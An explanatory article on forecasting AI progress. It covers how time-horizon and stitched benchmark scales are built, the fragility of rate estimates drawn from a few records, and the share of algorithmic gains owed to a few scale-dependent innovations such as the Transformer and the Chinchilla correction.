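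Changes to a test affect the estimated rate only when they affect models unevenly. If every horizon doubled, the line on a logarithmic chart would move up but keep its slope. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found roughly this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* by varying the human completion times behind the estimates. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It could still change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that remains untested.

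Estimates for recent models are the most sensitive to changes in method, because few tasks are hard enough to test these models' limits. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the statistical model that lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

### Stitching benchmarks together

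METR could connect its two versions because some models had taken both. Stitching applies the same idea to dozens of unrelated benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that the score of a model m on a benchmark b follows

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores change around that point.

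Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now uses 41 benchmarks. Two of them, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Epoch AI calculates that a model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar capability well, but over a narrower range.

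The scale needs an anchor because the scores don't determine its zero point or its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Halving all the capabilities and difficulties while doubling all the slopes also leaves them unchanged. Temperature scales are likewise set by fixing two points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. The paper fixes the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, at 0 and its slope at 1. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

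The paper's data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. From these scores, the researchers had to estimate 253 unknowns. To make sure the benchmarks overlapped, they dropped any model with scores on three or fewer. They then used least squares to find the values whose predicted scores came closest to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. The fit uses no release dates or training computation, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

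In an invented example, model A has taken only an easy test and model B only a hard one, but model L has taken both and so links the two tests.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – |
| L | 88% | 27% |
| B | – | 73% |

Rearranging the formula gives C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α for a score p, where ln(p / (1 − p)) is called the log-odds. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the easy test's difficulty is set to 0 to anchor the scale.

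1. A's score of 50% has log-odds of 0, so A's capability is 0.
2. L's score of 88% on the easy test has log-odds of 2, so L's capability is 2.
3. L's score of 27% on the hard test has log-odds of −1. L is 1 unit below the hard test, whose difficulty is therefore 3.
4. B's score of 73% has log-odds of 1, so B's capability is 3 + 1 = 4.

B is 4 units ahead of A, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts the missing scores, 98% for B on the easy test and 5% for A on the hard one.

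The answer depends on the assumed slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, its difficulty would be 2.5 and B's capability only 3. We can't tell which slope is right from a single shared model, so stitching in practice needs several.

To check whether the real scale predicts something outside the benchmarks, the researchers used about 60% of the models in METR's data to convert capability into time horizons, and tested the conversion on the rest. The scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Stitching measures capability, which rises when developers spend more on training as well as when algorithms improve, so estimating algorithmic progress from it also requires data on computation.

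### Where stitching fails

A single number can't describe a model that is good at some things and bad at others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field. A shift in developers' priorities, such as towards coding, can therefore change the trend a forecaster is using if the mix of benchmarks favours that shift.

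*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with four, one each for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. But four of its ten runs settled on a different solution, which moved the dates at which models would overtake groups of humans by a few months to years. More dimensions mean more unknowns to estimate, and sparse data may not be enough to determine them.

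Most models score close to zero on new benchmarks, which puts them on the flat part of the curve, where a large difference in capability hardly changes the score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. Scores at the top of the curve are equally uninformative. Moving from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while moving from 50% to 51% adds 0.04, so near the ceiling a single mislabelled question can greatly change a model's estimated capability.

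Links between old and new tests can also be too weak. Anthropic uses an internal version of the ECI with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, so few results connect the private benchmarks to the public ones that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

To test how much can be learned from a few shared models, Costa took seven models measured on both versions of METR's time horizon and fitted a straight line relating the logarithms of their old and new horizons. A slope of 1 would mean that every horizon had changed by the same factor. The estimate was 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so a model with twice another's horizon on the old version would typically have about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one. Reliably detecting a slope that differs from 1 by 10% would take about 31 shared models.

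The choice of scale matters too. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 1.31 in percentages but 0.98 in log-odds, so in log-odds the new test looked like the old one with a constant amount of difficulty added. Stitching relies on log-odds, which suits this pair, but six models are too few to confirm that the pattern holds elsewhere.

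### What the Bayesian ECI changes

In the original paper, the fit gave one best value for each model. The error bars showed how far a value could move before the overall fit became 5% worse, which measures sensitivity and is not a direct measure of probability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a version that estimates a range of plausible values for each capability and difficulty. Epoch AI now reports the average of that range, with a 90% interval from its 5th to its 95th percentile.

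The new method makes direct comparisons easier by drawing thousands of complete sets of plausible values. The share of sets in which one model ranks above another estimates the probability that it is more capable. Two models' intervals can overlap even when one is ahead in nearly every set, because errors in the estimated difficulty of a shared benchmark shift both models' values in the same direction.

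Each benchmark also has its own level of noise. If σ_b is the typical error at a predicted score of 50%, the error at a predicted score μ is

2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ)).

At 90% it is 0.6 times as large as at 50%, and at 99% it is 0.2 times. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify for an ECI, which guarantees some evidence from the informative part of the curve. A model that qualifies also keeps its scores outside that range.

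The method can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9%. Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. A score of 99.9% has log-odds of 6.9 and one of 99.99% has 9.2, so the replacement value changes how far ahead a perfect score appears to place a model.

The two anchor models' scores have no uncertainty by definition, and every other interval describes a position relative to them. This matters more as new models move beyond the anchors. In November 2026 Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is 24 points above GPT-5. The intervals are also calculated as if the single-number formula and the choice of benchmarks were correct, so they probably understate the total uncertainty. Because Epoch AI fits all the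 data together, new results can change an old model's score, so a forecaster should keep a dated copy of the scores used.

### An audit of the public record

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, but found that the data couldn't support the forecast and audited them instead. The audit uses evidence up to 12 August 2026 and covers 62 AI models, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, including releases, test results and corrections. Costa gave each event its own date and source so that a later correction wouldn't silently overwrite an earlier result.

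The main problem was connecting capability to resources. Of the 62 models, 43 had an estimate of training computation and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both. All 26 models with a time horizon were closed, and most closed models had no computation estimate. A line through the seven points can't separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation, better data or a change in testing, even though it looks smooth.

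Most of the results also came from one source, METR, which supplied 52 of the 71 events that contained a substantive measurement, or 73%. Only six came from peer-reviewed publications. Costa measured the concentration by squaring each source's share of the events and adding up the squares, which gave 0.542. The inverse is 1.85, so although 16 sources contributed, the record is slightly less diverse than one split equally between two sources. If METR's tasks favour a certain kind of model, most of the record has the same bias, and adding more METR results won't reveal it.

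These figures describe a sample that Costa selected, and it omits some models known at the time. METR dominates the sample partly because the aim was to link computation to METR's time horizon. The stitched data are much broader, with 38 benchmarks in the original paper. But stitching can't supply missing computation figures, so the shortage of models with both kinds of data remains a problem for estimating algorithmic progress at the frontier.

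Costa recommends planning the links in advance by choosing a set of models that covers the whole range of old scores and running all of them on each new version of a test. Open-weight models would be good candidates because their training computation is usually known and people can still run them after a developer would have withdrawn a closed model. None of the 35 open-weight models in the audit had a METR time horizon, so measuring even ten would more than double the number of models with both a time horizon and known training computation.

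## Estimating a rate of progress from a few points

Once the results share a scale, the rate of progress is the slope of a line through them. With only four points, different ways of fitting that line can give very different slopes, though with hundreds they would give nearly the same one. In the invented series, the computation needed was 1,000 units in year 0, 100 in year 3, 10 in year 5 and 1 in year 10, and it is now year 12. The table gives six estimates of the slope and the further fall in computation each implies over the next ten years.

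| Method | Orders of magnitude per year | Halving time (months) | Predicted fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First record to last record | 0.30 | 12 | 1,000-fold |
| First record to today | 0.25 | 14 | 320-fold |
| Regression on the four records | 0.30 | 12 | 1,040-fold |
| Regression on yearly values, carried forward | 0.27 | 13 | 560-fold |
| Regression without the latest record | 0.39 | 9 | 8,900-fold |
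| Year 5 to today | 0.14 | 25 | 27-fold |

The steepest slope is less than three times the shallowest, but the ten-year forecasts of computation differ by a factor of 330, because each forecast multiplies the slope by ten and then exponentiates the result.

### Why the six slopes differ

The series has improved by three orders of magnitude. That is 0.30 orders of magnitude per year over the ten years up to the latest record, or 0.25 over the twelve years up to today, so the estimate depends on which end date the forecaster chooses. In year 9 the rate since the start was 0.22, because the series had improved by only two orders of magnitude. It rose to 0.30 in year 10, when the latest record was set, and has fallen since. If there is no new record by year 15, it will be 0.20.

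Ending the calculation at the latest record overstates the rate of progress, because it leaves out the time since then. Including the two years without a new record gives 0.25, which is the better average for the whole period. It may be slightly too low, since someone could be close to the next improvement and a record series doesn't include unfinished work.

The start of the window matters just as much. Measuring from year 5 gives 0.14 because the window starts just after one record and ends in the middle of a gap, so it contains one improvement in seven years. Starting just before the year-5 record adds a second improvement and doubles the rate to 0.29. The same thing happens in real data. In the AlexNet series, a window ending in May 2019 gives 0.48 orders of magnitude per year if it starts just before MobileNet's record and 0.28 if it starts just after.

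Regression uses all the points instead of just two. It finds the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points, and the slope of that line is

slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²,

where t is a record's date, y is the logarithm of its computation, and the bars mark averages. For the four records, the average date is 4.5 and the average logarithm is 1.5, so the slope is −16/53, a fall of 0.30 a year.

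In a regression, however, records farther from the average date have more influence on the slope. Year 10 is 5.5 years from the average, and the square of that distance, 30.25, makes up 57% of the 53 in the denominator. Without the year-10 record, the line is fitted to three records that came in quick succession, and the slope rises to 0.39. A forecaster in year 5 would have found this same slope and predicted a requirement of 0.13 units by year 10, when the record was actually 1 unit.

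### Filling in the years between records

Four values are very few for a regression. Carrying forward gives the series a value for every year by repeating the latest record until a new one arrives. The series is then 1,000 units for years 0 to 2, 100 for years 3 and 4, 10 for years 5 to 9, and 1 for years 10 to 12. The slope of these 13 values is 0.27, a little lower than for the records alone, mainly because the repeated 1s at the end add the unfinished gap after the last record.

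The slope is reasonable, but its error bar is much too narrow. The usual formula for a 95% interval treats every value as a separate measurement with its own random error, but the five values for years 5 to 9 are a single measurement repeated five times. Repeating it every month instead of every year makes the problem worse.

| Values used | Number of values | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
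| Records only | 4 | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.47 |
| Yearly, carried forward | 13 | 0.27 | 0.22 to 0.33 |
| Monthly, carried forward | 145 | 0.28 | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| Yearly, interpolated up to year 10 | 11 | 0.31 | 0.27 to 0.35 |

The third row contains no discoveries beyond those in the first, yet its interval is about a tenth as wide. The first row's interval is the most credible of the four, but even that one is doubtful, because the formula assumes independent errors and each record must be lower than the one before it. A regression on records will therefore show some progress in any series with at least two records.

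Interpolation draws a straight line between consecutive records on the logarithmic scale. This gives year 7 a value of 4 units, although the best method known in year 7 needed 10. The value for year 7 also depends on the record from year 10, so a forecaster who uses interpolated values to test an old forecast is using information from the future. Interpolation can't provide values for years 11 and 12, because there is no later record. It makes sense for something that changes smoothly and is measured only occasionally. For a record of the best known method, carrying the last value forward is accurate, as long as the error bars are based on the number of improvements and not the number of rows.

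### Lines through the cheapest models

Most estimates of algorithmic progress in AI take one of two approaches, which Epoch AI nicknames "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics". The first applies the method above to models that reached a given score with record-low training compute.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, did this for models released between 2023 and 2025. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's estimates of training computation with scores on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Scher set a threshold at every fifth point on the index and fitted a separate line for each. Some of the results were these:

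| Score required | Records | Period | Orders of magnitude per year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 1.85 | 70 |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 0.93 | 8.6 |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 2.32 | 210 |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 1.22 | 17 |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 4.48 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 0.32 | 2.1 |

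The median across all the thresholds is 1.21 orders of magnitude per year, or 16-fold progress. Scher also calculated an average using subjective weights, which were zero for thresholds of 50 and above. That average was 1.76 orders of magnitude per year, or 57-fold, which is rounded to "60×" in the title.

That average depends heavily on one threshold. Leaving out the score of 45 lowers it from 1.76 (57-fold) to 1.39 (25-fold). The record at 45 began with Grok 3, a very large model from xAI. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with far less computation, by Epoch AI's estimate, but methods clearly had not improved by an order of magnitude in that week. The line for a score of 10 is no more reliable. It has three records, and removing one gives a slope between 0.06 and 7.0, depending on which is removed.

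Epoch AI gives an even more extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation. If that fivefold fall repeated every month, it would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year. Two points a month apart provide almost no evidence about a yearly rate.

One critic argued that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, were the main cause of Scher's results. Their developers had used huge amounts of computation to make up for weak methods, so any competent successor would look like rapid progress. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the two models weren't the main cause, but pointed out that the average had fallen a lot for the removal of only two models.

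Other parts of the criticism are stronger. Newer models probably get more training aimed at the benchmarks themselves. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, get part of their score from computation at the time of use, which the training figures leave out. Some of the measured saving therefore reflects computation that has moved from training to use. The method also relies on the lowest computation estimate at each score, so an estimate that is too low can set a false record. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a figure of about 200-fold until Scher corrected a couple of wrong entries.

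Scher's figures describe catch-up, meaning how fast later developers can reach a result that someone has already achieved. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can train on the earlier model's outputs and already know that the goal is possible. The figures are therefore more relevant to how quickly a dangerous ability could spread than to how quickly the best models will improve.

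The median is the better summary of this evidence, since a single extreme threshold can't move it far. Epoch AI also lists a similar direct calculation from the stitched benchmark data, with a central estimate of 10-fold and a range from 2-fold to 400-fold. Scher's and the critic's forecasts were closer than one would expect from their argument. For the year to September 2026, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall in the computation needed to score 65, and the critic forecast a 13-fold fall.

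### Fitting a statistical model

The alternative is to choose an equation that links performance, resources and time, and fit it to every model at once. This uses many more data points, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the equation describes the relationship.

Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law, a formula for how a language model's loss falls as it grows. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. If N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the amount of training data, the law is

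L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited resources, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods have the same effect as extra parameters and extra data, and that this effect grows exponentially with the date, Y:

L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−q(Y − Y₀)).

Y₀ is a reference year, and p and q describe how fast the two terms shrink as methods improve. The benefit of better methods is equivalent to doubling the data every T_D = (β/q) · ln 2 years, and to doubling the parameters every T_N = (α/p) · ln 2 years. Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up:

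1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

For example, if methods doubled the effective parameters every 24 months and the effective data every 12, the computation needed would halve every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, using tests of how well each one predicts Wikipedia and newspaper text. The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. That is 0.43 orders of magnitude per year, or a yearly factor of 2.7 with an interval from 1.8 to 6.4. In the conference version of the paper, the estimate is still about 8 months, but the 90% interval runs from 2 to 22 months, which is a yearly factor of 1.5 to 64.

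Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of equation. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of it by leaving out one model at a time and checking how well the fit to the others predicted it. The ten best versions together gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, they used no more than three models from any one paper. Near-copies would make the result look more certain than it was, as carried-forward values do.

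A couple of hundred models can be too few once a forecaster divides them into groups. When Ho and colleagues kept only the networks that didn't use the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, they lost about half the data. The estimated halving time barely changed, at 8.8 months, but its interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time would mean that methods were getting worse. Developers also introduced better methods and bigger budgets at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of the two lowered the loss.

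### When developers differ in their methods

The equation treats every developer's methods as equally good in a given year, which can't be right. Whitfill (2025) showed in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption can bias the estimated rate in either direction.

In the simplest case, data is the only resource and the rate of progress is q/β, where q is the yearly fall in loss from better methods and β is the fall from more data. Suppose the best-funded developers have both the largest datasets and the best methods. Their models do well for both reasons, but the fit attributes the whole advantage to data. The estimate of β is therefore too high, which makes algorithmic progress look slower than it was.

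The opposite could also happen. A developer with excellent methods might lead the market with a modest dataset and see no reason to pay for a bigger one, while a weaker rival makes up for poor methods with more data. In that case the models with the most data don't do especially well, so the estimate of β is too low and the estimated rate of progress is too high.

Whitfill simulated positive and negative correlations between dataset size and quality of methods, using the real dates and dataset sizes from the study. With true progress set at 45% a year, the fit estimated 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much methods vary between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

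Some evidence on which case applies comes from experiments that keep the method fixed and change only the resources. They give a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. If this bias caused the whole gap, the estimated rate of progress would be about nine times too high, and the true rate would be about 0.05 orders of magnitude (roughly 12%) per year instead of 0.43.

The bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attribute the low β to the range of model sizes in their data. A rate of 12% a year would also be far below the 72% a year for the AlexNet series, whose networks Hernandez and Brown trained themselves, though those networks were for images. Still, the objection applies to nearly every estimate that relies on models developers chose to build. Avoiding it would take experiments, or an outside event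 that changed how much computation developers had without changing their methods.

### One parameter and a fiftyfold range

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies a simpler equation to its stitched capability scores. For a model with capability C and training computation F,

C = k · ln F + b.

The parameter k is the capability gained from more computation, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate takes two steps:

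1. Find k from families of models that share the same methods and data and differ mainly in size. Only three families had enough data: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168.
2. Use that k to calculate b for every model, and measure how fast b rises among the most capable ones. It rose by 0.297 a year.

The computation needed for a fixed capability then falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This factor ranges from 1 to 50 across the three families.

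| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

Most of the spread comes from k. Since b is C − k · ln F, the yearly rate of progress is

(rise in b) / k = (rise in C) / k − (rise in ln F).

Suppose capability rises by 0.6 a year while computation grows fivefold, so that ln F rises by 1.61. With k at 0.20, the rate is 3.00 − 1.61 = 1.39, or a factor of 4 a year. With k at 0.12, it is 5.00 − 1.61 = 3.39, or a factor of 30 a year. The models, scores and computation are the same in both cases, but a smaller k means that extra computation helps less, so better methods must account for more of the improvement.

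The researchers were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Twelve models from one company therefore determine most of the answer, no matter how many others the second step includes. The equation also assumes that k is constant over time, which would be wrong if some innovations help more at larger scales.

### Prices, and slopes that change with age

Prices are easier to find than figures for training computation, and they show that a slope can depend on how long ago someone first reached the score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 13-fold a year overall, 7- to 10-fold on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

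Prices fell much faster for scores that models had only just reached. The decline began at 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year (1.87 orders of magnitude). Two years later it was 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year (0.67 orders of magnitude). Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium when they are first to offer a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

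Extrapolating from a recently reached threshold can therefore produce large errors. At the initial rate, the price would fall 5,600-fold in two years, but if the slope declines linearly from 1.87 to 0.67 over that time, the price would fall about 350-fold. A similar effect may have steepened a few of Scher's lines, which begin when a model first reaches the score. However, training computation carries no premium, and Scher's line for a score of 40 was not unusually steep even though it covered only eight months.

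Besides algorithms, a price also reflects the cost of chips, the seller's profit margin and any willingness to sell at a loss. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that the price per token (a token is a short piece of text) fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the performance required. This measure doesn't account for reasoning models producing many more tokens per answer.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, instead used the cost of running a whole benchmark and tried to separate the causes. They regressed the logarithm of the cost on the date and the log-odds of the score, using prices between April 2024 and November 2025. To reduce the effect of profit margins, they looked at open-weight models, because any company can host them and competition should keep their prices close to cost. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which they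 took to be 30% a year.

In the table, GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions and AIME is a mathematics competition. "Frontier" models are those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

| Models | Yearly fall in cost | After removing hardware | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, frontier | 5.3× | 3.7× | 1.7 to 8.1 |
| GPQA Diamond, frontier, open-weight | 4.6× | 3.2× | 1.5 to 6.8 |
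| GPQA Diamond, all open-weight | 1.2× | 0.85× | 0.4 to 1.7 |
| AIME, frontier | 11.7× | 8.2× | 3.7 to 18.1 |
| AIME, frontier, open-weight | 4.7× | 3.3× | 1.4 to 7.9 |
| AIME, all open-weight | 2.7× | 1.9× | 1.0 to 3.6 |

For AIME, the 11.7-fold fall splits into factors of about 2.5 for competition, 1.4 for hardware and 3.3 for algorithms. The paper's estimate that algorithms contribute about 3-fold a year comes from the two frontier open-weight rows. That estimate covers progress in running models, which may differ from progress in training them.

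The estimate depends heavily on using only frontier models. With all open-weight models, the GPQA Diamond figure falls below 1, which would mean running costs rose slightly after the hardware adjustment. Gundlach and colleagues reasonably reply that many developers aim for something other than low cost on these tests, such as speed. The intervals may also be too narrow, because a model enters the data again each time its price changes, and the GPQA Diamond data has 138 prices for 93 models.

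The rate also varies with the required score. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Models usually reached the high scores most recently, so recency could explain part of this difference.

### A best guess and some checks

Anson Ho, first author of both the 2024 language-model study and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reviewed the estimates in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. Ho's best guess was that the training computation needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. On the base-10 logarithmic scale, that is 1.0 a year, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.7. The guess covers all of training, including the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. The published estimates mostly leave out those stages. Ho added that his numbers might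 change from day to day.

Ho's main argument for fast progress is that different methods all point to it. Individual comparisons also support it. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as GPT-3 and scored far higher on the MMLU knowledge test, which suggests progress of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Several of the estimates use the same computation figures and the same kinds of benchmark, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. MIRI expects 20-fold progress a year overall, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Both intervals start at 2-fold, so the disagreement is mostly about how fast progress could be.

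With so few points, a forecaster should recalculate the rate in several ways before relying on it:

- **Drop each point in turn.** For the four invented records, this gives slopes of 0.27, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.39, so the latest record matters most. In real data, find the records again after each removal, because a result that the missing one had beaten may now count.
- **Move the window.** Start it just before an early record and then just after, and end it both at the latest record and today. If the rate doubles, report the range.
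- **Change the threshold.** If a harder score gives a steeper slope, compare it with the easier one at the same age, counting from when a model first reached each score.

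## When a few innovations account for most of the trend

The estimates in the previous section all describe progress as a slope, which doesn't show how many inventions produced it. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a language model that came out almost six years later. If progress runs at about 10-fold a year, the later model should be a million times more efficient, but its design isn't different enough to make that plausible. A few inventions may have become more valuable as training runs grew, or much of the gain may have come from better data.

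Ho and colleagues' equation can't distinguish either possibility from a steady stream of small inventions, because they assumed that methods improve by the same factor every year. The equation would produce a smooth curve even if there had been only one invention.

### Testing improvements separately and together

Ho and colleagues' work implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind it. They started with ablations on a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, replacing one modern part with its older version and measuring how much more computation the network then needed to reach the same loss.

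Most of the gains were small. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from normalizing signals before each layer instead of after it. A newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, a newer activation function 1.17-fold, and newer learning-rate schedules less than 1.05-fold.

Forecasters usually multiply such gains together. To test whether this is right, Gundlach and colleagues built a Transformer with older versions of four of its parts, and an LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward. A Transformer instead compares all the pieces of a passage directly.

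| Comparison | Separate gains multiplied | Gain measured together |
|---|---|---|
| Old-style to modern Transformer | 3.55× | 1.33× |
| LSTM to modern Transformer | 21.7× | 7.9× |

Multiplying overstates the gain in both rows. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old part works especially badly in a modern network, so swapping back one part at a time exaggerates how much each modern part contributes. The size of the discrepancy depends on how they measure it. The table's measured figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many training runs, while individual runs give 2.7 and 5.9.

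Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for changes they hadn't tested: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each piece of text), 3-fold for better datasets, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting up text. The product is 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76-fold, which is about 290 times smaller than 22,000. Even 76-fold is probably too high, because it comes from multiplying separate gains.

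### Gains that grow with the training run

The ablations measured every improvement at one small scale. To see whether the gains change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each design:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Old-style Transformer: L − 1.9 = 74.9 · C^(−0.089)

L is the loss, C is the training computation, and 1.9 is the loss that no amount of computation can remove. The Transformer's loss falls faster as C grows. The modern Transformer's exponent, −0.093, is almost the same as the old one's, so the four later changes help by a similar factor at every scale.

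Setting the right-hand sides equal and solving gives the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM,

f(C) = (39.7 / 74.9)^(1/0.067) · C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ · C^0.328,

where C is the Transformer's computation. The gain is about 6 at 10¹⁵ operations, 29 at 10¹⁷ and 1,300 at 10²². Each tenfold increase in the training run slightly more than doubles it.

A second scale-dependent innovation corrected earlier advice on network size. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger networks. In 2022, the team behind a model called Chinchilla showed that training data should grow about as fast as the network. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction using published formulas instead of testing it. Their equation gives only a 1.2-fold gain at 10²⁰ operations, which may explain why the mistake went unnoticed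 for two years. The gain is 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²², their figure for a large training run in 2023, and 46-fold at 10²⁵.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² operations | Share of total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain. The formula for f(C) covers both, because the experiments used well-balanced training. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure. Developers of small models gained far less. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain, compared with 32-fold from Moore's law.

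### One invention, eight years of progress

Suppose researchers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in year 0, when the largest training run uses 10¹⁸ operations, and then invent nothing else. Training runs grow tenfold every two years. The gains below come from the formula for f(C).

| Year | Transformer's computation | LSTM's computation for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁸ | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62× |
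| 2 | 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 130× |
| 4 | 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²² | 280× |
| 6 | 10²¹ | 6.0 × 10²³ | 600× |
| 8 | 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300× |

The gain grows 21-fold in eight years, or 0.16 orders of magnitude (46%) per year. On a logarithmic chart, the points form a straight line. Only the budgets changed after year 0, but a forecaster who knew just the gains would see steady algorithmic progress.

The measured rate also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers with mixture-of-experts designs. These models improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every piece of text. The second rate is zero because Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts gives the same 2-fold gain over dense Transformers at every scale.

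Zero is probably too low. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of more than 300 trained models, found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts grows with computation and exceeded 7-fold in a model with 17.5 billion parameters. This suggests some continuing progress when measured against dense Transformers too, though much of it would again come from larger runs.

### If computation stops growing

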